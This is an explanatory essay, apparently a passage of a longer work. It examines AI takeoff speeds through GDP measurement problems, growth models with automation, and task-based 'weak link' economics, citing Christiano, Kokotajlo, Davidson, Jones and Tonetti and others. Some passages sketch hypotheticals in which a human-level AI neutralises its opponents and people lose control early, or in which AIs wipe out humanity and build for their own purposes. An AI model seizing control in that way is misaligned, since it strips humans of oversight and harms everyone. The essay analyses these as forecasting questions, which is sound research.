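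In the reply's modern equivalent, American output would double in fifteen years and then again in seven, and only at the end of the second doubling would observers accept that growth had changed. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought, but still held that Europe's dominance was settled by the time the figures for 1700 could have shown a change. The old figures are too rough to establish the exact order of events, but they suggest that growth in the conquering countries gave more warning than growth in world output. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP.

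In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he also proposed a different definition of slow takeoff. By this definition, a takeoff is slower the more these conditions hold before the point of no return: smaller AI failures have given people something to learn from, the leading systems differ from one another, the public is alarmed, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. This is closer to what people care about when they ask about takeoff speed but, as he admits, much harder to measure.

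Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over a country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents. It is too expensive to transform industry straight away, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, although people lost control early and with little warning. In Kokotajlo's opposite case, profitable AI products have alarmed everyone for years, but installing robots and self-driving cars takes so long that growth later leaps from 3% to 300%, which would count as fast under the same test. These stories show that the measures can give different results, but not how often they would. Kokotajlo expects some correlation between them and says his arguments are not conclusive.

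### How prices can hide a leap in production

Statisticians can't add tonnes of apples to tonnes of brass, so they weight each product by its price. That causes trouble when prices change a lot. John Wentworth's essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives the example of an economy that makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each selling for $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

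Output triples at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but rises only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. Both calculations are correct, and they describe the same apples and brass. The essay argues that official figures are closer to the lower answer over long periods, because statisticians use recent prices, which give little weight to goods that have become cheap. It estimates that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion or more since 1960, but American real GDP has grown only about sixfold.

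Large and enormous advances in AI are hard to tell apart by their effect on purchasing power, because in both cases nearly all of the remaining cost comes from goods that AI can't make cheaper. Suppose a basket contains $50 of goods that AI can make cheaper and $50 of goods that it can't. If the first group becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs half a cent more than $50. For someone with a fixed money income, purchasing power rises by 82% in the first case and about 100% in the second.

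The United States and most other rich countries now use chaining, which helps by updating the price weights regularly and linking the results. The American method takes the geometric mean of the two answers for apples and brass, which gives a doubling. Under chaining, a product counts heavily for as long as people spend heavily on it. Once it has shrunk to 1% of spending, doubling its production adds only about one percentage point to that year's growth.

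New products can make the effect stronger. Suppose AI makes every existing product cheaper and also makes a new one possible. Once people have plenty of the old products, they spend most of their extra income on the new one, until the old products' share of spending settles at 1/67. If output of the old products then doubles each year while output of the new one stays flat, GDP grows by 100% divided by 67, or 1.5% a year. Without the new product, GDP would have grown by 100% a year, yet people are better off with it. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that technology could in principle accelerate by many orders of magnitude while real GDP growth hardly changed.

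Wentworth argues that if price weights smooth the real GDP curve, the curve is very weak evidence about how smoothly technology improved. This weakens the argument gradualists sometimes make that AI's effects will be smooth because real GDP has grown smoothly through many changes in technology, but it isn't a reason to expect a sudden takeoff.

### Why output may still be a useful barometer

Critics of Wentworth's essay replied that cheap goods should get a low weight. If people already have all the brass they want, another thousand tonnes are worth little to them, and a measure of economic value should reflect that. Prices at least indicate what buyers would give up for a bit more of each product.

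The price problem is also worst when an advance is confined to a few products. Wentworth notes that between about the 1830s and the 1960s almost every major industry improved quickly, including housing, so GDP should have grown quickly. An industrial explosion would be similarly broad. If robots could build houses, power stations and more robots, few large categories of spending would stay expensive enough to hold GDP down. A revolution in software is less likely to show up in GDP than one in factories, unless new products change what people buy.

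Replying to Kokotajlo about delays, Christiano says he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies can put a new system to work and raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. He also thinks growth is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage, because they depend on overlapping abilities. Kokotajlo found the point about product cycles helpful but did not change his view.

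Past technologies give Christiano less support. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that inventions such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer required costly reorganisation and could lower output at first. AI that installs itself as software might avoid much of this reorganisation, but robots and new factories would not. Fast growth would therefore be strong evidence that AI was transforming the world, but ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence against this.

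### Measures that could show the change earlier

AI's growth would be visible in AI revenue before it was visible in total output. If human output is worth $100 trillion a year and AI output grows tenfold annually, AI produces about $1.25 billion a year four years before the start of the year in which total output doubles. Over the next four years, that rises to $12.5 billion, $125 billion, $1.25 trillion and then $12.5 trillion. Total output barely changes until the last of these increases. If AI output instead triples annually, it is already $1.2 trillion four years before the doubling begins.

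Christiano said the biggest question was probably how much revenue AI would generate before transformative AI. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the takeoff counted as slow would depend on how accountants valued speculative investment in AI. Research that pays off later can have a small value based on today's wages but an enormous one based on the future income it creates, so the same events could count as a fast takeoff under one valuation and a slow one under the other. Revenue also excludes work that a company does for itself. If AI developers used most of their systems for their own research, spending on AI would be a better measure than revenue.

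Share prices can move earlier still, because investors pay for profits they expect. Kokotajlo considers the share prices of AI companies a significantly better measure than world GDP, though not a great one. They reflect beliefs about competition, regulation and who will keep the profits as well as beliefs about AI, and they can rise in expectation of profits that never arrive.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, explore measuring living standards by how much money people will give up for a lower risk of death. One of their examples is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. More of the goods he already owned could have done little for him, but a medicine that didn't yet exist could have saved his life. Their work is preliminary, and because the measure tracks how well people live, it could miss an AI-built industry that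 didn't improve their lives.

Physical quantities avoid the weighting problem because they can be measured without prices. In Wentworth's example, a count of brass shows a fivefold rise whatever brass costs. Tonnes of steel, numbers of robots and chips, and total energy use would show an industrial explosion even if its products became nearly free or were never sold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests that GDP would probably still work as a measure even after AI had wiped out humanity, if someone could put a dollar value on what the AIs built for their own purposes, which measuring energy use would not require.

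Energy figures can also fail to reflect AI progress. Better software can make AI far more capable on the same computers and electricity, and one expensive system advising a government would hardly show in a national total. Energy figures would be more useful for detecting secret AI. A state or company that kept its best AI off the market might report no revenue from it, but its data centres would still draw power.

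## Growth models in which automation makes growth accelerate

A forecast of how AI will change world output depends on what makes output grow. Any theory of growth has to fit the facts that world growth sped up enormously over the last ten thousand years, but that growth in the richest countries has barely changed since the late nineteenth century. Some standard models fit both facts, and in most of them growth speeds up again once machines can replace workers.

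### The record of past growth

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares this steady trend with a much longer one in which growth accelerated. Growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve that fits the estimates back to 10,000 BC reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson trusts the steady trend more for the near future, because its data are more recent and reliable. For later decades, he gives more weight to the long acceleration.

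Hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity on a particular date, have a poor forecasting record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and projected that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, interprets economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. His preferred version, from a 2000 revision, has three periods.

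| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model missed the historical estimates by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which also had output reaching infinity in 2004. But his model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier, and it has since predicted growth poorly. It treats the world economy as still moving from the farming mode to the industrial one, so growth in 2020 should have been halfway between the two, at about 5.5% a year. The real figure is closer to 3%.

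If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every one to two weeks. The abstract of Hanson's December 2000 version says days. Hanson calls these suggestions fantastic, but notes that earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. Two or three past transitions are far too few to support such a precise number, but they are a reason not to assume today's growth rate is permanent.

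Hanson also estimated how abrupt each change was. He found that the change from hunting to farming was sharp and the change from farming to industry was gradual. He thinks this is because hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. This fits the check by AI Impacts, whose two apparent exceptions to Christiano's rule both came before 3000 BC. AI Impacts also found a near miss in the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled after not having doubled in the previous 1,200 years. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so part of the later growth was recovery. The agreement between Hanson and AI Impacts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used figures that the economic historian Brad De Long derived from rough estimates of ancient population.

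Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth sped up continuously or in separate modes. The next acceleration should also be gradual if growth sped up continuously, but a change as sharp as the shift to farming is possible if it came in modes. The data can't settle this, so we have to consider what causes growth to speed up.

### When machines supply the labour

Economists often write output as

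Y = A × K^α × L^(1 − α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, about a third. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, because there are fewer people to run each one. The capital stock grows at the rate

s ÷ (K/Y) − δ,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, K/Y is the capital-output ratio, and δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. As machines pile up, K/Y rises and growth falls. With 20% saving and 5% depreciation, growth stops when capital is worth four years of output, because replacing worn-out machines then uses up all the saving. Real economies keep growing because their technology improves and their workforces expand.

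If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines doubles output. The ratio of capital to output (K/Y) then stays constant, and growth continues at the same rate. The table assumes 5% depreciation.

| Saving rate | Capital-output ratio | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 50% | 3 | 11.7% | 6 years |
| 50% | 1 | 45% | 1.5 years |

In the top row, machines do all the work and growth is still about what it is today. For full automation to bring much faster growth, people have to invest more of what they produce, or machines have to produce more relative to what they cost. (Data on which industries buy from which give estimates of how productive such machines could be.)

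Better technology then speeds growth up further, since it lets each machine build more machines in a year. If machines became 2% more productive every year, an economy that started out growing at 11.7% a year would be growing at more than 30% after about 37 years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), calls this double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but output never becomes infinite.

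Trammell and Korinek also show that only the machine-building industries need full automation. Suppose robots can build robots, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and people, with a third of the income going to the machines' owners. If the number of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by 10%.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *The limits to explosive growth* that this kind of growth is fragile because it depends on α being exactly 1. If α is even slightly lower, extra machines bring diminishing returns and growth eventually fades. This is correct, but the fading can take a long time. Suppose natural resources are the only input that machines can't replace, and they earn 5% of income, so that α is 0.95. An economy that starts growing by 45% a year would still be growing by about 30% a year after its capital had increased a thousandfold.

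Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about natural resources, which earn less than 5% of income today. In their model, automation raises α from 0.33 to 0.95, and long-run growth rises from 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times. They accept that a resource with no good substitute would eventually stop growth. They doubt that energy will do so soon, because the world uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight.

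### When output pays for ideas

An idea is unlike a machine in that any number of people can use it at once. A larger economy can pay for more researchers, and their discoveries make everyone more productive. Many growth models describe research as

growth of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β,

where R is the amount of research and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, for example because they duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A permanent doubling of research then raises technology by a factor of 2^(λ/β) in the long run. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated λ/β at about a third, so twice as much research gives technology that is about 26% better.

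Suppose people reinvest a fixed share of output in capital and research, and double both. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^α, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by a further 2^(λ/β). If

α + λ/β > 1,

output more than doubles. It can then pay for an even larger increase in the next round, and growth rises without limit. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is steady. If it is below 1, each round is weaker than the last, and growth fades unless something else keeps it going.

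This condition can explain why growth first accelerated and then levelled off. Before industry, extra output mostly went to feeding more people, so labour grew with output. The α in the condition was then close to 1, and growth accelerated. This changed in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. More output still led to more machines but no longer to more people, so α fell to about a third. Adding a third for research gives only two thirds, too little for growth to accelerate. Davidson argues that growth has stayed level since then because the number of researchers grew about as fast as ideas became harder to find. He adds that the same theory implies slower growth as population growth slows, and he considers stagnation highly plausible if AI doesn't change this.

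AI that can replace workers would restore the loop, because output could again buy more workers, now as chips and robots. If λ/β is a third, growth accelerates once α passes two thirds, so in this model growth can accelerate before automation is complete. This result assumes that machines can partly make up for a shortage of human work. If some human tasks are essential and hard to replace, as in a model by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, the threshold is much harder to reach.

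Automating research but not production raises long-run growth much less. Trammell and Korinek find that, if λ/β is a third, it raises long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With the population growing by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%. Growth could still boom temporarily before settling at that rate. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. They also estimate that this capacity has been doubling every ten months.

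They list several reasons why λ/β might be higher when machines do the research. Copying the best researcher avoids the drop in average ability that comes with hiring more people, and one study that allows for this drop puts the ratio at three fifths. One large AI system might also share what it knows better than many separate brains can. (Estimates for AI software are higher still, and they matter for feedback within AI research.)

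Other theories don't allow this acceleration. If experiments have to happen one after another, extra researchers soon stop helping. Companies may also have little reason to pay for an invention if a rival will make it obsolete within weeks. And if AI learns mainly from data that the economy produces, research can't get far ahead of production.

### How large the acceleration could be

Davidson asks whether the world economy could grow explosively, by more than 30% a year, before 2100. He finds that a wide range of models predict explosive growth if AI can replace people both in producing goods and in research. Growth in these models speeds up smoothly, and in many of them output also becomes infinite at a finite date. He concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain.

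The economists in the largest survey he found disagreed. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey showed them figures for 1900 to 2000 and didn't mention AI or the longer acceleration, so it is weak evidence of what they would have said if they had considered full automation.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will occur this century. Their three arguments lead to different growth paths. If α + λ/β > 1, output follows a smooth hyperbola. A fast-growing stock of AI workers can produce a steady growth rate above 30% even if technology stands still. A burst of rapid automation produces a temporary surge in growth. If automation eventually raised output tenfold, growth would average 30%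 a year over nine years, but only 2.3% a year over a century.

Their argument about AI workers comes down to what one costs. With technology fixed and little depreciation, growth passes 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is again the saving rate. At 2023 prices, they estimated that hardware and electricity to match one human brain cost about $15,000, which is low enough if people save 20% of output. If they save only 10%, the limit falls to about $5,600.

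The estimate leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each, but expect prices to fall as use spreads. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, each would cost $115,000 in total, and by their formula people would have to save 83% of what they produced. Many jobs don't need a robot, so this exaggerates the problem. Still, unless robots become far cheaper, the calculation makes a much stronger case for explosive growth from automating office work than from automating factories.

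*GATE* (2025), a model by the research institute Epoch AI, combines these mechanisms. Computing power determines how good AI is, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power and research. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to build up capital quickly than slowly. These costs spread out investment and make growth smoother. Epoch AI released the model as an interactive tool, and its results depend on the values users choose. Trammell and Korinek list it among models that predict almost complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid growth, and warn that such models are partly speculative.

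### Where a kink could come from

The curve of output could also have a kink, where the growth rate changes abruptly. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank all tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do tasks up to a limit that rises steadily, so they take over the simplest tasks first. Every task is essential, and on an automated task one unit of capital does the work of one person.

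At first machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. People are scarce, so wages are high and each extra machine helps less than the last. As automation advances, machines are spread over more tasks and people over fewer. When the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, each automated task has as much capital as each remaining task has labour. With ten machines per worker, this happens at 10/11, or 91%. Beyond that point there aren't enough machines, so it makes sense for some people to go back to automated tasks. An extra machine now adds as much as an extra worker, returns to capital stop diminishing, and output can grow as fast as people build machines, even though automation is incomplete.

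Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, much as it has in the past. If machines can do every task within 20 years, growth settles at 18% a year. If this takes only five years, the takeoff comes sooner, and wages collapse after about three years, before automation is complete. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start rising again around year nine, when there are enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

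In the simulation, machines produce half their own value each year, people end up saving 56% of output, and depreciation is 10%, so growth is 56% ÷ 2 − 10% = 18%. The result therefore depends as much on the saving rate as on how productive the machines are, and historically few countries have saved even 40%.

The size of the kink depends on how many machines already exist when automation is nearly complete. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value in their simulations. Output is 1 when people do all the tasks.

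| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output with 10 machines per worker | Output with 1,000 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 25 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 |
| 100% | 11 | 1,001 |

With ten machines per worker, automating the last tenth of tasks adds almost nothing to output, and growth then continues only as factories build more machines. With a thousand machines per worker, the same step raises output elevenfold, because the shortage of human work had left a huge amount of machine capacity idle.

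With the values in the simulation, investors would normally stop at about 89 machines per worker, rather than a thousand, while people were still needed for a tenth of the tasks. At 99% automation, they would eventually want about 8,900. A large jump at the end is therefore most likely if automation stalls on the last few tasks long enough for machines to accumulate. If AI instead learned to do everything within a year or two, while robots were still rare, output would grow only as fast as factories could build more robots.

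Korinek and Suh also model the case where machines do research. Once enough of both research and production is automated, output in their model reaches infinity in finite time. If some resource is fixed, output eventually stagnates instead.

### Whether past automation counts against the models

People have been automating work for two centuries, and growth in the United States has stayed at about 2%. The economist Matt Clancy considers this evidence against a growth explosion. He debated the question with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. Assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that growth would be at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more, and Clancy gave 10% to 20%.

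Clancy described a model in which invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks. The people who did them retrain, so every remaining task gets about 1% more workers. But invention also gets harder, and each task needs 1% more hours. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2% however much work machines have already taken over. For growth to explode, automation has to become much faster or reach 100%.

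Besiroglu accepted this but thought AI would make automation faster. Each earlier machine replaced a small piece of work, and firms had to reorganise around it, which was expensive. A general AI could take over many tasks at once. Progress also used to depend on human engineers, but money can now buy more computing power, and the amount used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months. He expected at most a few decades between having enough computing power to automate 20% of tasks and having enough to automate 90%.

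Clancy's own model shows how much that timing matters. Going from 20% to 90% automation leaves eight times as many people for each remaining task. If this takes 20 years, and invention gets 1% harder each year, growth rises from 2% to about 13%. If it takes a century, growth rises to only 6%. Steady past growth is therefore good evidence about slow automation but provides little evidence about fast automation. So far the speed-up has happened in computing, and Clancy noted that, as of 2023, the huge increase in computing power for AI had not raised economic growth.

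Clancy expects automation to stay slow because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, rockets have to fly before engineers can learn from them, some jobs produce little data for training AI, and many professions require a licence. No single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks that together they probably would. Besiroglu replied that companies could run many experiments at once, and that huge profits would put pressure on regulators. He also argued that a bottleneck may only delay growth, which would then come in a sudden spurt when machines take over the last tasks. The calculation with a thousand machines per worker supports this argument, but only if people keep building machines while the bottleneck lasts.

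Besiroglu and Clancy ended up disagreeing less than their first estimates implied. Besiroglu thought anything from 25% to 75% was reasonable. Clancy agreed that advanced AI would probably raise growth, but he doubted that models built to explain 2% growth are reliable at 20%.

### Why a singularity is not a jump

Output follows a smooth curve even in models where it reaches infinity on some date (a mathematical singularity). Erdil and Besiroglu describe hyperbolic growth as output, Y, rising at a rate proportional to Y^c, with c above 1. If machines can replace all labour and λ/β is a third, c is 4/3, and each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. An economy that starts with a 16-year doubling would take about 73 years to reach its first one-year doubling. Its four-year doubling would have ended ten years earlier, so this would be a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. Hyperbolic growth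 produces a fast takeoff only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the last, which requires c above 3.

A singularity doesn't require fast automation either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns each task from data produced by people and machines doing the work. If the amount of capital is fixed, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. If people can also invest in more capital, output reaches infinity in finite time, even if additional data helps less and less. This happens because capital and data keep increasing each other for as long as the equations hold, but no real economy could follow the equations that far.

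In these models, a sudden change comes from switching to a new source of growth and doesn't require a singularity. An economy that went straight from 3% growth to a steady 100% would have a fast takeoff, although its output would never become infinite. To grow at 100% a year with 50% saving and 5% depreciation, machines would have to produce 2.1 times their own value every year, about four times as much as Korinek and Suh assume.

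## Tasks that resist automation as a brake on growth

In economic theory, the counterpart to Clancy's many small bottlenecks is the *weak link*, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle enough to leak. The economist Michael Kremer named his O-ring theory of economic development (1993) after the accident.

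*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of a process in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. It argues that the tasks left to people could hold growth down, but that growth could still explode if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones, one of the three, still thinks both outcomes are possible. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that large gains will have to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. How long the gains take to arrive depends on how essential the remaining tasks are and how fast machines take them over.

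### How the task model works

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe production as a fixed list of tasks. Tilling the soil, for example, is one task, whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a tractor guided by satellite. The output of task i is

Yᵢ = machine productivity in task i × machines + human productivity in task i × workers.

Machines and people can fully replace each other within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. It is much harder to make up for too little of one task with more of another. Total output is

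Y = Z × [Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where αᵢ is the weight of each task, Z covers other influences on productivity, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite.

The formula is easiest to understand when σ is 0.5. If Z is 1, it becomes

1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ,

which works like the time a journey takes. If a journey has four stages of an hour each, and three of them become instantaneous, the whole trip is four times as fast and can't get any faster until someone speeds up the fourth stage. This is Amdahl's law, which came up in the argument about mixed teams of people and AI.

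Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which makes weak links even more restrictive. They base this on published estimates of how easily machines can replace workers, most of which lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of switching a task from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. Spending on computers also fits a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American private business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share would have risen as computers became cheaper.

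### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Suppose AI could do everything that software does today in unlimited amounts, while people and machines carried on with every other task exactly as before. Output would then be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that now goes to the unlimited tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With a σ of 0.5, infinite software would make the United States about 2% richer. With 0.3, the gain would be 0.9%.

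σ matters much more when AI automates a larger share of the economy. Jones and Tonetti consider unlimited output of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn. With a σ of 0.3, GDP rises by only 18%. With 0.5 it rises by 50%, and with 0.75 it more than triples. Conversable Economist reports another of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19%. By the formula above, this implies a σ of about 0.2, whereas a σ of 0.5 would double GDP.

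All these figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. Suppose half the workforce did the cognitive tasks, then moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there. The number of workers in those jobs would double, and with a σ of 0.3 the gain from unlimited cognitive work would be about 48% instead of 18%. The gain would be larger once firms had built more machines for the extra workers.

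*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, gives a low estimate of AI's effect based on a simple rule that works for small changes. The productivity gain is the share of tasks that AI takes over or assists with, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in total factor productivity (TFP) of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

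This result depends mostly on the assumption that AI will reach fewer than 5% of tasks in ten years. If firms used AI for all of the affected tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same rule would give a rise of nearly 6%, or about 0.6 points a year. Jones and Tonetti cite a response by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate covers a single decade of partial adoption, so someone can accept it and still expect full automation to bring explosive growth.

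### What happens when freed workers move

A simple version of the task model separates the effect of automation from the effect of moving workers. Suppose all tasks are equally important, people initially do all of them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. Machines then take over a share f of the tasks and can produce unlimited amounts of each. If the people who did those tasks become idle, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has 1/(1 − f) times as many workers as before, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − f)² in total.

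| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if other workers stay put and freed workers are idle | Output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes late. If workers move, automating the first half of all tasks adds 3 units of output, while going from 80% to 90% adds 75. (The 95% row gives the basis for Binder's reply to arguments about bottlenecks, which is that people could still do one task in 20 and output could grow 20-fold.)

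How late it comes in calendar time depends on the pace of automation. Output in the last column quadruples every time the share of tasks left to people halves. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, each halving takes 34 years and output grows by 4% a year. Growth is still 4% when automation reaches 99%, after about 230 years.

If machines take over 10% of the original tasks every year, output grows by 23% in the first year, 44% in the fifth, 125% in the eighth and 300% in the ninth. With the same equation and value of σ as before, the model can therefore produce either a slow brake or a late surge. Even the surge is a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, because output more than quadruples in the four years before its first one-year doubling. A fast takeoff would require automation to stall and then leap ahead. For example, raising the automated share of tasks from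 50% to 90% within a year would multiply output by 25.

The largest numbers in the table are possible only with an enormous supply of machines. This is why automating the last tenth of tasks added so little in Korinek and Suh's case with ten machines per worker. The last column also assumes that people are equally good at every task. A programmer can't become a nurse or an electrician in a week, so if automation happened very fast, output would start nearer the middle column and move towards the last one as people retrained.

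Workers who concentrate on the remaining tasks can also become more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones thinks automating even 75% of a job's tasks can raise pay. If AI can do the whole job, as he expects for Uber drivers, pay falls.

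Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb study how this works within a single job in their paper *O-Ring Automation*. Following Kremer, they multiply the qualities of a job's tasks together, so one badly done task spoils the result. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the fraction of the day the worker spends on it. Half a day on each gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that does the first task at a quality of 0.4 is worse at it than the worker was, but the worker can now spend the whole day on the second task, and the result improves to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

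If the machine costs nothing, the firm should switch as soon as its quality passes 0.25. At that point output is the same with or without the machine, so adoption jumps while output rises smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve gradually. The number of tasks that AI can already do better than people is therefore a poor guide to when firms will adopt it.

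### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use their model to estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. A firm replaces people with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper. At that moment the two cost almost the same, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than people do. In the model,

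TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline consists of people getting better at their tasks plus everything else that affects productivity. TFP in American private business grew by about 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, but Jones and Tonetti estimate baseline growth at −0.1% a year or less. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's average share of income, 35%, gives about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total TFP growth.

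The estimate that people barely improved in seventy years excludes gains from better education, which the official statistics count separately. It also excludes gains from better computers, which the model counts as improvements in machines. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today is probably not much better than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

They then imagine that firms stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, but that the machines kept improving at the same rate as before. The tasks machines already did would become extremely cheap. But because people also need all the other tasks, they would spend a shrinking share of their income on the cheap ones, and capital's share of income would fall to nearly zero by 2023. Better machines would then hardly raise total output. In this scenario, at least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would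 disappear, and TFP would have risen by about 12% instead of 140%.

The same calculation gives smaller losses for single industries. For most of them, Jones and Tonetti suppose that automation stopped in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to accumulate. This removes 20% of TFP growth in computers, about half in retail and software, and 57% in motor vehicles. In agriculture, stopping automation in 1950 removes 28%. These calculations also assume that engineers would have kept improving machines at the same rate even if firms couldn't use them for new tasks.

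### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. People spend part of total output on finding new ideas, which make machines much better and people slightly better at their tasks. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

In their first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

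Long-run growth depends on whether people always remain necessary. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth rises towards 19% a year. The three paths are nearly indistinguishable for about the next 75 years, so ordinary growth figures from that period wouldn't show which path the economy was on.

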